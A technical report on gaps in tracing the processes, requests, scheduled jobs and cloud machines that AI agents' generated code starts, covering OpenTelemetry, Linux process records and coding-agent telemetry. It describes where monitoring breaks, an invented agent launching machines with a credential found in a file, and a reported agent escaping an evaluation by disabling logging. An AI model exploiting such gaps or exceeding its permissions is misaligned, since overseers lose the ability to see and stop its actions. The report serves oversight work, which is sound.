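# Lineage gaps when AI agents write and run their own code

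## Background: traces, processes and agent sessions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Many agents can write code and run it. That code can start other programs, send requests over the network, leave jobs running in the background and rent machines from a cloud provider. Lineage is the chain of causes that connects an agent's run, and a particular action within it, to each process, request, file and machine that resulted. The lineage has a gap where no record links an event to the run that caused it.

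Two kinds of record, both much older than AI agents, hold information about cause and effect in computer systems. Tracing tools follow a piece of work from one program to the next using identifiers that the programs pass along. The operating system records which process started which, whether or not the programs pass along identifiers.

### Distributed tracing

One purchase on a website may involve a dozen programs on as many machines. Distributed tracing links the records of what each program did. Each record, called a span, covers one step. It has a name, a start and end time, its own ID, and the ID of its parent span, which records the step that caused this one. All the spans from one piece of work share a trace ID and together form a trace.

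OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes tracing libraries and specifications, gives an example with three spans in *Traces*. The span `hello` has the ID `051581bf3cb55c13` and no parent, which makes it the root. The spans `hello-greetings` and `hello-salutations` both have that ID as their parent ID, so they are its children. Software that collects the spans can rebuild this tree from the IDs alone, even if the spans come from different data centres. A span that has lost its parent ID therefore looks like the root of a separate piece of work.

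Some work, such as a queued job, starts long after the step that triggered it. For these cases, OpenTelemetry provides span links, which connect a span in one trace to a span in another.

A program can name the parent of its span only if it learns the parent's ID. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes the exchange between two services. Service A puts the trace ID and its own span ID into its request. Service B reads them, opens a new span in the same trace and sets A's span as the parent. Engineers call these identifiers the trace context. In web requests they travel in a header named `traceparent`, and the standard for its format is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that publishes the web's technical standards. One of its examples reads:

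```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

Hyphens separate the four fields.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 16 bytes, as 32 hexadecimal digits; the same for every span in the trace |
| Parent span ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | 8 bytes, as 16 hexadecimal digits; the span of the program that sent the request |
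| Flags | `01` | Eight on-off bits, of which the standard defines only the last, "sampled"; when it is on, the sender may have recorded its own span |

In the same example, the server that receives this request has the span ID `00f067aa0ba902b7`. When it calls another service, it keeps the trace ID and puts its own span ID in the third field. The trace ID therefore stays the same along the whole path, while the parent span ID changes at each step that adds a span.

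The header carries only identifiers, and the spans go to a collector separately. A proxy can forward the header without recording anything, and a program can record spans but drop the header, so an unbroken trace requires both forwarding and recording. The header contains no proof of who wrote it. OpenTelemetry warns that outsiders may send forged trace headers, and suggests that services ignore or clean up context from untrusted sources. W3C requires the receiver to ignore the header if either ID is invalid. The request can still succeed, but the trace no longer links it to the sender.

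### The assumption behind tracing

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's internal tracing system, which had been in production for over two years and already used spans, parent IDs and trace IDs. The paper distinguishes two ways to connect a message with the request that caused it. A black-box scheme records only the messages and their times and infers the connections statistically, which requires a lot of data to be accurate. An annotation-based scheme has the programs tag every record with a shared identifier, which requires changing the programs.

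Google chose tagging, and made the changes in a few libraries that nearly all its programs already used. A thread handling a traced request keeps the trace context in its own storage. The library for deferred work saves the context with each postponed function and restores it when the function runs. The library for remote procedure calls, which handled nearly all communication between Google's programs, sends the IDs with each call. The core code took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java. Most application programmers had to do nothing. Sigelman and colleagues wanted this because they expected a system that relied on every programmer's active help to break often.

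Dapper's coverage was very good but not total. Out of thousands of applications, 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed some manual code to pass on the trace context. A very small number of programs communicated by other means, such as raw TCP sockets (plain network connections with no library on top), and did not support tracing at all. Google could only estimate the share of its processes that could produce traces, because processes that emit no trace data are invisible to Dapper.

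Dapper also recorded only a fraction of requests, to save resources. Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands gave enough information for many common uses. Sampling this sparsely is reasonable for finding a slow service but a poor fit for lineage, because the one unrecorded request may be the one that rented a machine.

Current tools still assume that programs use shared libraries that create spans and pass the context on. According to OpenTelemetry's *Instrumentation*, a system is observable only if code from its own components emits traces or other signals. A developer can write the necessary calls by hand, or an operator can attach instrumentation to a program without editing its source. OpenTelemetry's *Zero-code* lists the second option for .NET, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, but not for shell scripts. It typically covers the libraries a program uses, for example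 to make web requests or query a database, but not the application's own code. Somebody still has to put the instrumentation in place, which is easy to arrange for a service that runs for months but much harder for a script written just before it runs.

### The parts of an agent session

A session is one run of an agent on one assignment, from its first prompt until everything it started has ended. The agent's language model only produces text, some of which takes the form of tool calls, which are requests that name a tool and give its input. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each tool call and sends the result back to the model, which then either requests another call or finishes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's family of coding agents. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent Claude Code uses "harness" a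 little more broadly, to include the environment in which commands run. This report treats that environment as a separate part.

If the tool is a shell, its input may be a single command or a long script that the model has just written. Such generated code runs in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that separates it from other systems. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness and the sandbox at first shared one container. Anthropic later moved the harness out, partly because generated code had been running in the same container as credentials. An attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could obtain those credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment.

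The harness in that service now reaches the sandbox through a single interface, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool name and an input and returns a string. If a command starts a background server and prints nothing about it, the returned string contains no sign of the server.

Anthropic keeps an append-only log of model calls, tool calls and results, which it calls a "session". Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that a whole run can be reconstructed from this log. This is true of the exchange between model and harness, but the processes and connections that a command started appear in the log only if the command's output mentions them. The log can also stop growing while a background job is still running, and for lineage that job is part of the session.

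Sandboxes and sessions do not always correspond one to one. In Anthropic's design, a session may never need a sandbox, may use several, or may receive a new one after a crash, and one agent can hand a sandbox to another. A container's name therefore identifies the session behind an event only if someone has recorded which session held the container at the time.

Harnesses can emit their own traces. According to Anthropic's guide to monitoring agents, Claude Code produces spans once an operator turns on tracing. Each turn of the agent has a span, with a child span for every model request and every tool call. Each tool call's span has its own child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. Every span carries a session ID by default. If the agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent's spans nest under the tool call that started it. The harness sends traces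 every five seconds by default, and if someone kills it, it loses any trace data it has not yet sent.

This trace covers the session up to the start of the command. The `TRACEPARENT` environment variable can pass the trace context into the command, but this adds new spans only if the program being run emits them.

### How one Linux program starts another

A process is a running program, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each one a number called its process ID. On Linux, a program usually starts another in two steps, fork and exec. Fork duplicates the calling process, according to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*. The copy, or child, has its own process ID and keeps its creator's ID as its parent process ID. Exec then replaces the program inside the child with a different one. Exec does not create a new process, and the process ID stays the same. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*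 (2026) stresses this because people often describe the step wrongly.

Suppose a tool call makes a shell, process 200, run a Python script that downloads a file with the program `curl`. The shell forks, and the child, process 201, is a copy of the shell until it calls exec and becomes Python. Python also forks, and its child, process 202, becomes `curl`. The kernel now records 201 as the parent of 202, and 200 as the parent of 201. Anyone who reads these numbers while the processes are alive can trace the download back to the shell.

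A child process gets copies of its parent's file descriptors, the handles through which a process uses files and network connections, so one process can send data over a connection that another opened. A forked child also inherits a copy of its parent's environment, according to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. The environment is a list of `name=value` strings that programs commonly use for settings. At exec, however, the calling program supplies the new program's environment and can put anything in it. The sample program in the manual's entry for execve passes an empty list. A value in the environment will often reach every descendant of a process, but any program along the way can alter or remove it.

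A process's parent ID changes if its parent exits first. Suppose Python leaves `curl` running in the background and exits. According to Linux man-pages' *getpid(2)*, a request for the parent of `curl` then returns the ID of the process that has adopted it. This is either init, the first process on the system, or another process with the role of "subreaper". The parent ID no longer leads back through 201, and only a record made at the moment of the fork would preserve that link. Containers commonly number their processes separately from the host. If a process's parent belongs to a different numbering, a request for the parent's ID returns 0, so the chain visible from inside the container ends at the first process.

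A trace span exists only if a program records it, but its parent pointer can refer to a span on another machine. The kernel assigns every process a parent whether or not the program records anything, but the parent's process ID has no meaning on other machines and doesn't show which assignment the process was serving. Linux can also group processes in a cgroup, a named set that new child processes join automatically.

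### What lineage is for

The simplest use of lineage is to list everything a session started, including what has already finished. To find out what is still running, an operator needs records of what started and what ended on every machine involved, because a script may have exited hours ago and left a rented server running.

Assigning responsibility requires a link from the session to a person or an organisation, which credentials do not always provide. Anthropic notes that Claude Code attaches identity details to its events but takes them from the credential it uses to call Anthropic. When a company serves many customers from one deployment, those details identify the company's credential, not the customer the agent acted for, so the company has to add the customer's identity itself.

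A stop order is the most demanding case because ending the harness prevents further tool calls, but programs that are already running may continue. A Linux process can arrange to receive a signal when its parent dies, but fork clears that setting in each new child, so by default a child gets no signal. The order has to cover every surviving process, every job and machine elsewhere, and any temporary cloud credentials that still work, because anyone holding those credentials may be able to start more. Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox to address a similar danger, that an attacker with the right tokens could open new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

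These uses need different degrees of precision. Tracing an event to a session is enough to stop the run or find the customer behind it. To explain why a file disappeared, or to check whether a person approved the command that deleted it, an investigator needs to trace the event to the specific tool call within the run that caused it.

Some attribution methods can trace an event only to a session, while others can trace it to a single tool call. A label that stays the same for a whole session, such as the name of a sandbox that no other session uses, identifies the session but doesn't distinguish between its tool calls. To identify a tool call, the record must include something that changes with each call, such as the span ID in the trace context or a note of which process each call started. Timestamps are a weak substitute because tool calls can overlap and a background process can outlive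 the call that launched it.

Even a complete record can link a file to more than one tool call. Suppose the third call in a session starts a web server, and the ninth sends the server a request that makes it write a file. The file traces back to the third call by process ancestry but to the ninth by the path of the request. The file needed both calls, and either attribution leads to the same session.

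## Finding where the record breaks

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to collect prices from several suppliers. The agent writes a Python script, `collect.py`, and runs it with a single shell tool call, `python3 collect.py`. The script starts four worker processes, which create new HTTP clients and send a total of 12 web requests. `collect.py` also starts a second script that keeps polling a website in the background, adds an entry to cron (the Linux service that runs commands on a schedule), and launches two virtual machines with a cloud access key it found in a file. Then `collect.py` exits and the tool call returns. The cron entry runs once, that night.

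| Effect | Number | Where the record breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker processes | 4 | Subprocess |
| Web requests | 12 | New HTTP client |
| Polling script | 1 | Background script |
| Cron job that fires | 1 | Background script |
| Virtual machines | 2 | Cloud call with raw credentials |
| Total | 20 | |

The total excludes `collect.py`, because the tool call names it, and the calls to the cloud provider, because the machines they created are already counted. For these 20 effects, the harness's trace contains one tool span, plus child spans that record how long parts of the same call took.

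Even the tool span depends on settings. Tracing is off by default in Claude Code, and Anthropic notes that when an operator turns it on, the spans omit the command's text unless another setting adds it. A settings file inside a repository can also turn off a whole category of telemetry, such as logs, unless the operator has fixed that setting elsewhere. An empty record may therefore mean only that tracing was off, so the first thing to check is whether the tool span exists.

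Even with the extra detail on, the record of this call would read `python3 collect.py`. The script's text was an input to the earlier tool call that wrote the file. Claude Code logs an event for each completed call, but it truncates any input value longer than 512 characters, so the logged text could easily omit the lines that launch the machines.

Passing trace context can fail at four steps. The sender may not hold the current context or may not attach it, and the receiver may not read it or may not record a span. If the receiver records no spans, the trace contains nothing about it. If it records spans without the context, its first span is a root span with a new trace ID.

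### Subprocesses

The harness can put its trace context in the shell's environment, and the four workers will often inherit a copy. In the example they do, but the trace contains nothing about them because neither `collect.py` nor the workers have code that reads the context or records a span.

A script that does use a tracing library can fail differently. The library normally keeps the current span in its process's memory, which exec discards when it loads a new program. When a worker starts through exec and loads the library again, it has no current span, so it records a root span unless it also reads the context from its environment. The worker also needs the address of a collector to send the span to. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not pass its own telemetry settings to the commands it runs, so the address has to come from elsewhere, such as the command itself. Without it, the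 span never reaches the operator, and the trace again contains nothing.

Attaching instrumentation to a parent process does not guarantee that its children get it. OpenTelemetry's automatic instrumentation for Python relies on `PYTHONPATH`, an environment variable that lists places from which Python loads code. *Prune autoinstrumentation sitecustomize module directory from PYTHONPATH immediately* (aabmass, 2022) changed the tool to remove its own directory from that variable as soon as it has loaded, so programs launched through exec start without instrumentation. The change was made to prevent a loop in which the setup code starts a subprocess, which runs the same setup code and starts another. *feat: add ability to auto-instrument subprocesses* (herin049, 2026) proposed an option to instrument subprocesses, using a web server with four workers as its example.

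Comparing the processes that ran in the sandbox during the tool call with the spans that carry the call's trace ID reveals missing subprocesses. Here the comparison would show five Python processes, `collect.py` and its workers, and no spans from any of them. The list of processes has to come from records made as each one starts, because a worker that runs for half a second will exit before anyone runs `ps`. A separate search for root spans from sandbox machines finds the other kind of failure, in which the program recorded spans but had no link to its parent span.

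### New HTTP clients

An instrumented program adds the `traceparent` header in code that wraps its HTTP client. Some instrumentation covers every client that a library creates within the process, while some covers only the clients that a developer has registered. The workers in the example create their clients in processes that have neither kind, so all 12 requests go out without the header and still succeed.

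Under the W3C standard's processing model, a service that receives a request without a `traceparent` creates a new trace ID and parent ID. If all 12 requests went to a traced service inside the user's company, that service would record 12 root spans in 12 separate traces. A supplier's website may do the same in its own tracing system, but the agent's operator cannot see that system, so the operator's records contain nothing from it.

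An operator who tests only the harness's own connections can miss a break in the record. Claude Code can add the header to its requests to the model and to tool servers it reaches over HTTP through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An operator who tests a traced MCP server through Claude Code may therefore see an unbroken trace and conclude that all requests to that server are covered. But a request from `collect.py` to the same server would still arrive without the header.

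A root span can result from a missing header, but W3C's rules also have a receiver start a new trace when it cannot parse the header's version field, and a service may restart traces on purpose, for instance when requests come from outside callers. To tell these cases apart, the service has to log the header exactly as it arrived. A request with no header from a sandbox's address probably came from generated code. If several sandboxes share an outgoing address, the operator can narrow the source only to that group. For requests to outside websites, the operator can only compare the connections that left the sandbox with the client spans in the trace, and the example has no client spans.

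### Background scripts and scheduled jobs

When `collect.py` exits, the shell returns and the harness closes the tool span, typically with a success flag and a duration of a few seconds. The polling script keeps running. It may still have the correct trace context in its environment, but it records no spans, so the trace ends where the tool call ended. If it did record spans, their parent would be a span that had ended minutes or hours earlier. OpenTelemetry's span links suit delayed work like this, but the script would have to create the link itself.

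The cron job never has the trace context, because the cron service starts it in a separate environment, possibly long after the agent has stopped. Any spans from the job would begin a new trace.

Files can carry work across the same gap. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a paper on tracking processes and files from inside the Linux kernel, describes an agent whose script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. It reports that the renamed file carried no trace context to the independent monitor process downstream. In a delayed case, a polling process tried to read a file derived from the agent's work tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended. The tracing product in the comparison was Langfuse. The paper notes that Langfuse can connect programs that explicitly pass a shared context, but these programs did not pass one.

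An operator can catch the polling script by listing the sandbox's processes just after the tool call returns and looking for any that were not there before. Parent IDs don't help by then, because `collect.py` has exited. The cron entry would not appear in that list, because it is only a line of text in a file until it fires. To find it, the operator has to compare the scheduled jobs before and after the call.

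### Cloud calls with raw credentials

`collect.py` launches the virtual machines by sending signed requests to the cloud provider. Adding a trace header to those requests would achieve little, because a provider's control systems do not normally add spans to a customer's trace. The provider records which credential signed each request. In the example that record is misleading, because the key in the file belongs to whoever created it. Suppose the key came from an account for nightly software builds. The provider's audit log then shows two machine launches by the build account, and the agent's trace shows none. Software on the new machines may record spans, but they will be root spans, because nothing passed the trace context to the machines when they started.

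Temporary credentials issued to the session would identify it only if the script used them, and a script that finds another key could use that instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that shell commands bypass the markers it provides for agent activity.

Detection has to start from the audit log. Searching the logged tool calls for cloud commands would find nothing here, because they contain only `python3 collect.py`. An investigator can use the audit log to list every machine created during the session and afterwards, then pick out those launched with a key that nobody issued to an agent. If the audit log includes the address that sent the request, the investigator can compare it with the sandbox's outgoing address.

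*ExecWeave* (2026), which proposes a way to join agents' records with those of the operating system, warns that joining them by timestamp alone is unsafe. Tool calls overlap, subagents work at the same time, and a shell or wrapper may stand between the request and the program that acts on it. If three sessions were active when the machines started, the launch time alone does not show which session started them.

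### Why generated code rarely has instrumentation

Much of this gap would close if `collect.py` recorded spans and passed the context on. Google could arrange this for its own programs because nearly all of them used the same few libraries. A generated script uses whichever library the model picks, or calls a command such as `curl`, in a sandbox that probably has no tracing library set up. The script may run only once, for three seconds. Setting up a collector and sending the last spans before the program exits could take more code than the task itself.

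The people who assign the work seldom ask for telemetry either. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied 4,550 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by agents in open-source projects. For 1,308 of them, the researchers found a linked task description or a file of standing instructions for agents. Only 61 of these (4.7%) came with any instruction about logging, tracing or observability.

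Asking agents to add logging did not help much. They complied with 5 of 41 such instructions, by the paper's own counts. Most of the 41 were in standing instruction files, which may never have reached the agent, so the figure probably understates how well agents follow requests they receive. The study's headline failure rate of 67% matches the rate for the 15 instructions in task descriptions, of which agents followed 5.

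In maintained projects, people can add missing logging during review, and they often do. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging in the agents' pull requests. But nobody reviews a script that an agent writes, runs and deletes, either for bugs or for missing telemetry.

Even software that agents build for production often lacks traces. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash specifications for 200 systems made of small cooperating services. They ran the generated systems and injected faults, such as a crashed database. They judged the systems by their logs because traces and metrics were often incomplete or missing. Depending on the model, the logs contained explicit evidence of the fault in 4.95% to 13.99% of cases. Counting only the systems that ran, the best figure was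 20.62%. Written guidance on observability raised GPT-5.5's figure from 4.95% to 13.62% and the other two models' figures by less than three percentage points.

These experiments measured whether logs revealed faults, not whether they recorded lineage, and the specifications described systems that somebody would want to monitor. A throwaway script probably contains even less telemetry, though neither study measured that.

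Traces were once missing partly because models lacked the skill to add them. In *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, the software company Quesma asked 14 models to add tracing to existing programs, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 29% of the time. The models that have since replaced them may do much better when asked, but nobody asks for tracing in a script like `collect.py`.

Operators can supply some instrumentation themselves. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes a new system package that sets up automatic instrumentation on a Linux machine with one command. If operators build it into a sandbox's image, some scripts could emit spans without the model doing anything. The package presumably wouldn't cover shell scripts or anything a script starts on another machine.

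### What coding agents record about a tool call

With no spans from the generated code, the record of the session has to come from the harness's own telemetry, which varies between products. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (August 2026) reports a field test of five coding agents: Claude Code, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Kovrr gave them the same task, across six sessions, and captured what they sent to a live OpenTelemetry collector. Kovrr sells a product that joins agents' telemetry with other records, so it has a commercial interest in finding that telemetry alone is not enough.

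Four of the five agents recorded both the shell command and its output. An operator who collects only traces could miss these details, because several agents put the security-relevant material in their logs. Four agents also recorded approvals of actions, using their own names for these records, while Copilot CLI recorded none. Gemini CLI distinguished a person's approval from an automatic one.

The five agents used widely different names for the values they recorded. OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for AI telemetry, which begin with `gen_ai.`. The share of span attributes (the named values attached to a span) that used them ranged from 5% to 100% across the agents. For example, one agent reports the amount of text sent to the model as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, while another calls it `input_tokens`. A search for the standard name misses the second agent without any warning. The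 standard is also unfinished. All 188 stability labels that Kovrr found in its definitions were marked "development", so an agent that conforms today may use different names after an update.

Inconsistent names matter for lineage when the missing value is the session identifier. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, groups spans into a conversation by `gen_ai.conversation.id` and requires that value on every span. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on recording the work of coding agents, notes that OpenTelemetry's AI spans don't share a session identity across tools by default. If a developer uses both Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, someone has to build the link between the two tools' records.

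The tools also differ in how they identify the user. Claude Code, Cowork and Codex CLI included a company email address and account ID in at least part of their telemetry, according to Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* (2026). Copilot CLI sent a scrambled pseudonym and Gemini CLI sent a username and machine name, which an operator must map to a person. The test covered only one task and six sessions, and these details change with product updates, so the results are best read as a list of things to check in one's own installation.

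None of the agents in the test was trying to avoid being recorded. Kovrr contrasts this with a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a security evaluation and took about 17,600 actions inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent joined the internal network using an option that turned logging off.

Kovrr argues more broadly that even an honest and complete tool span records only an attempt. Codex CLI logged the command and everything it printed, but that log does not establish whether the credential had permission, whether the resource existed or whether anything changed. Kovrr says a command to delete an object from a company's production storage would leave a span with the same structure as the harmless test command. The command text would differ, and the output might too.

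Suppose that, in the worked example, the provider refuses both launches, and `collect.py` ignores the errors and prints nothing about them. The harness would then log the same command, output and success flag as if both machines had started.

The effects of an agent's code appear in records that other systems write. By default, AWS CloudTrail, which logs calls to AWS services, records changes such as a machine launch and whether AWS authorised the call. Because AWS writes this log, the agent's telemetry settings cannot switch it off. It omits individual reads from storage unless customers turn on and pay for those records. Kovrr concedes that when several agents share a credential, matching the log to their telemetry yields a set of possible actors rather than a single one.

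None of those records contains the request. A process record would show Python starting four workers, and CloudTrail would show a build account launching two machines, but neither would show that the user had asked only for prices. An investigator would need the exchange between the model and the harness to see that. Kovrr says the tool call "exists in exactly one place", the agent's telemetry. This is slightly too strong, because *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captured the same exchange from outside the harness by reading the model's decrypted traffic on the agent's machine. The tool still had to combine that traffic with kernel records, because only the kernel records show which processes ran.

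## Passing trace context through the environment

The easiest fix is to put the trace context in an environment variable before a command starts. Child processes usually inherit the environment, so the variable often reaches every process that a tool call starts on the same machine. Each program still has to read the variable and record its own span, and generated code rarely does either.

### The OpenTelemetry specification

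OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* defines how to pass trace context through the environment. A carrier is whatever holds the identifiers being passed to the next program, such as the headers of a web request or, here, the environment. OpenTelemetry added the first version to its specification in April 2025 and moved it to beta a year later, in release 1.56.0. It is now a release candidate, so details could still change.

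| Variable | Content |
|---|---|
| `TRACEPARENT` | The same value as the `traceparent` header |
| `TRACESTATE` | Additional trace data in vendors' own formats |
| `BAGGAGE` | Any keys and values that later programs should receive, such as a customer number |

To form an environment variable name, a library changes the letters in a header name to upper case and replaces anything other than a letter, digit or underscore with an underscore. For example, the older header `x-b3-traceid` becomes `X_B3_TRACEID`. Since release 1.58.0, OpenTelemetry has specified that libraries read only the converted names. If a script on Linux exports `traceparent` in lower case, a conforming library won't find it.

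A parent process normally copies its environment, writes the current context into the copy and starts the child with it. The child reads the context once, at startup. OpenTelemetry forbids its language libraries from starting child processes as part of this mechanism, so the application has to pass the copy to whatever function starts the child. OpenTelemetry's Python library has one class for reading the context and another for writing it, and a program has to use them explicitly. *OpenTelemetry.Context.Environment* (Duncan, 2024) describes a Haskell version in which the child's main function has to extract the context itself. Support also varies in maturity, with the Java code in an "incubator" module and the JavaScript code in an "experimental" directory.

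If a parent process records a span but doesn't write that span's ID into the copy of the environment its children receive, they inherit the older value. If `collect.py` did this, its workers' spans would have the tool call's span as their parent, so the workers would look like siblings of `collect.py`. An investigator could still trace the workers to the right tool call but would be wrong about which process started them.

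The R package callr, which starts R subprocesses, uses this method successfully. It sets all three variables and adds a start-up hook to each child, which reads them and opens a span under the parent's span. In a test in the documentation, a child returns its `TRACEPARENT`, and the value matches the parent's trace ID and span ID. This works because callr controls both the code that sets the variables and the code that reads them, while an agent's harness controls only the code that sets them.

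OpenTelemetry warns that all code in a process can generally read its environment, and that other processes or users with the right permissions often can too. It advises against putting sensitive information there, especially on systems that several customers share. The warning matters most for `BAGGAGE`, because an instrumented HTTP client may copy its contents into requests to outside websites. A parent ID passed through the environment, like one passed in the header, does not prove which tool call started a program.

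### Claude Code's rules

According to Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, Claude Code produces traces only after an operator sets both `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA=1` and uses `OTEL_TRACES_EXPORTER` to choose where to send spans. Each Bash or PowerShell command then receives a `TRACEPARENT` for the `claude_code.tool.execution` span that wraps it. The value changes with every call, so a child span that uses it can be traced to a single tool call.

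Each user prompt in an interactive session starts a new root span, so a session with five prompts produces five traces. A script's spans share a trace ID with the harness's spans, but only the harness's spans have Claude Code's session ID. To trace a script's span to a session, an investigator has to find a harness span in the same trace and read the session ID from it. Anthropic notes that an operator can switch that ID off through `OTEL_METRICS_INCLUDE_SESSION_ID`, which would break this link.

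An instrumented script also needs the collector's address and any login headers, but Claude Code withholds these along with every other variable whose name begins with `OTEL_`. The model can write them into each command, or an operator can build them into the sandbox if its network allows connections to the collector. Generated code could read any password among them. Anthropic similarly warns against putting collector tokens in the variables of its cloud environments, because anyone who uses an environment can read them.

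Some companies set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to send model requests through their own gateway. Claude Code then stops adding trace headers to those requests, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognise. It also stops passing `TRACEPARENT` to shell commands, even though that variable never goes through the gateway. An operator who adds a gateway to monitor the model can therefore lose the link to subprocesses. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` restores that link.

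Claude Code can also receive trace context from the program that launches it when it runs through the Agent SDK (Anthropic's library for building agents) or with the non-interactive option `-p`. Its spans then appear under the caller's span. Interactive sessions ignore an inbound `TRACEPARENT` so that they don't pick up an unrelated value from a build system or container.

These rules also affect agents that start other agents. If an agent runs `claude -p` in a shell command, the second agent can join the first one's trace, provided it gets its own telemetry settings. An interactive session started the same way would begin a new trace. The Python SDK adds the variables a developer supplies to the inherited environment, but the TypeScript SDK replaces the inherited environment with them. A TypeScript program that supplies only one variable therefore removes any telemetry settings that Claude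 Code would have inherited.

### Other harnesses and build systems

The Copilot SDK is a library for building on GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub, when the agent calls a function that the developer has registered as a tool, it includes the trace context in the call message. The Python and .NET versions of the SDK make it the current context automatically. A Go function receives a ready-made context and has to use it as the parent of its spans. A Node.js function receives plain strings and has to restore the context itself. GitHub's guide describes no environment variable for shell commands, so a registered function that launches a program would have to write the context into that program's environment.

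Build systems have a similar problem because they also run scripts that someone else wrote. GitLab says in *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a plan for its automated build jobs, that job scripts receive no `TRACEPARENT` and that every exported pipeline (a group of jobs) gets a random trace ID.

GitLab proposes calculating the IDs instead. The trace ID would be the top pipeline's number, written as 32 hexadecimal digits. The span ID would be the first 16 digits of a SHA-256 hash of the pipeline number, the job number and a label for the type of span. Any component with those numbers could compute the same IDs without receiving them. A harness could calculate IDs from its session and tool call numbers in the same way.

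All five tasks in the plan's first two phases were still open. Even after they are finished, scripts will have to forward the value themselves, for example with `curl -H "traceparent: $TRACEPARENT"`. The plan warns that a retried job could receive a stale value and attach its work to the wrong span. Jenkins, another build system, already has a plugin that passes `TRACEPARENT` to the tools it runs, and release-engineering's *opentelemetry ext cli java* helps Java tools read it.

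### Adding instrumentation at start-up

Since generated code rarely reads `TRACEPARENT`, the operator has to add code that does. Several languages can load extra code before a program's first line:

- Python imports a module called `sitecustomize` at start-up if it finds one. The `opentelemetry-instrument` command from OpenTelemetry detects the packages a program uses and adds tracing to those it can.
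- Node.js reads extra options from the variable `NODE_OPTIONS`, which can name a module to load first.
- Java reads `JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS`, which can contain a `-javaagent` flag. As Last9, a monitoring vendor, explains, Java calls the agent's `premain()` method at start-up, and the agent then alters the program's compiled classes as they load.

The OpenTelemetry Injector can set such variables for a whole machine. OpenTelemetry (2025) tells administrators to list a small shared library in the file `/etc/ld.so.preload`. Linux then loads the library into every dynamically linked program, meaning one that loads shared libraries when it starts. The Injector's library finds the C library in the process's memory, looks up its `setenv` function and calls that function to add the settings for Java, Node.js and .NET. The Injector can also read `OTEL_` variables from a file, which is one way to supply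 the collector address that Claude Code does not pass on.

Those 2025 instructions do not list Python, although OpenTelemetry's announcement of the Injector does. An operator who expects the Injector to cover a script like `collect.py` should check that the installed version supports Python.

Instrumentation that loads correctly may still ignore `TRACEPARENT`, because reading the context is a separate step. In Python, an operator can add that step to the start-up hook:

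```python
import os
from opentelemetry import context, propagate

parent = propagate.extract({"traceparent": os.environ.get("TRACEPARENT", "")})
context.attach(parent)
```

New spans in the main thread will then have the tool call's span as their parent. It also helps if the hook records a "process started" span and ends it immediately, because a script that never uses a traced library would otherwise leave no span. A span that covered the whole life of the process would not be sent until the process ended, which is too late if someone needs to find a background script while it is still running.

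Start-up instrumentation fails in several ordinary situations.

A statically linked program, as many Go programs are, has its libraries built in and does not use the dynamic loader, so Linux never loads the Injector into it. The experimental *opentelemetry injector* worked with even fewer programs because it required a runtime dynamically linked to glibc, the most common C library on Linux. Dynamic linking alone is not enough. The Injector can load into `curl`, but `curl` does not use settings meant for Java or Node.js.

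A script can start a child process with an empty environment, which removes `TRACEPARENT` along with `NODE_OPTIONS` and similar settings. The Injector can restore its own settings because it loads through `/etc/ld.so.preload`, a file that clearing the environment doesn't affect. It cannot restore `TRACEPARENT`, so the child records a root span.

Agents often create a Python virtual environment, which has its own interpreter and package directory and may not contain the hook. OpenTelemetry's *Troubleshooting Python automatic instrumentation issues* says that users of the uv package manager must reinstall the instrumentation after every `uv sync`. So an agent that fixes a missing dependency mid-session could accidentally remove the tracing.

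The automatic trace headers that Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation [Python]* describes require instrumentation for each HTTP client, such as `requests` or `httpx`. A request sent through an unsupported library or written directly to a network socket gets no automatic span or header.

### Spans lost at exit

Tracing libraries usually hold finished spans in memory and send them in batches. When Claude Code exits cleanly, it tries to send the remaining spans but gives up after a short timeout, so a slow collector can make it lose spans. By default, it also discards data without showing an error when the collector is unreachable. A program that uses the Agent SDK can capture these errors by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` and reading the agent's error output. If the harness's span is lost but the script's span arrives, the script's span refers to a parent missing from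 the record.

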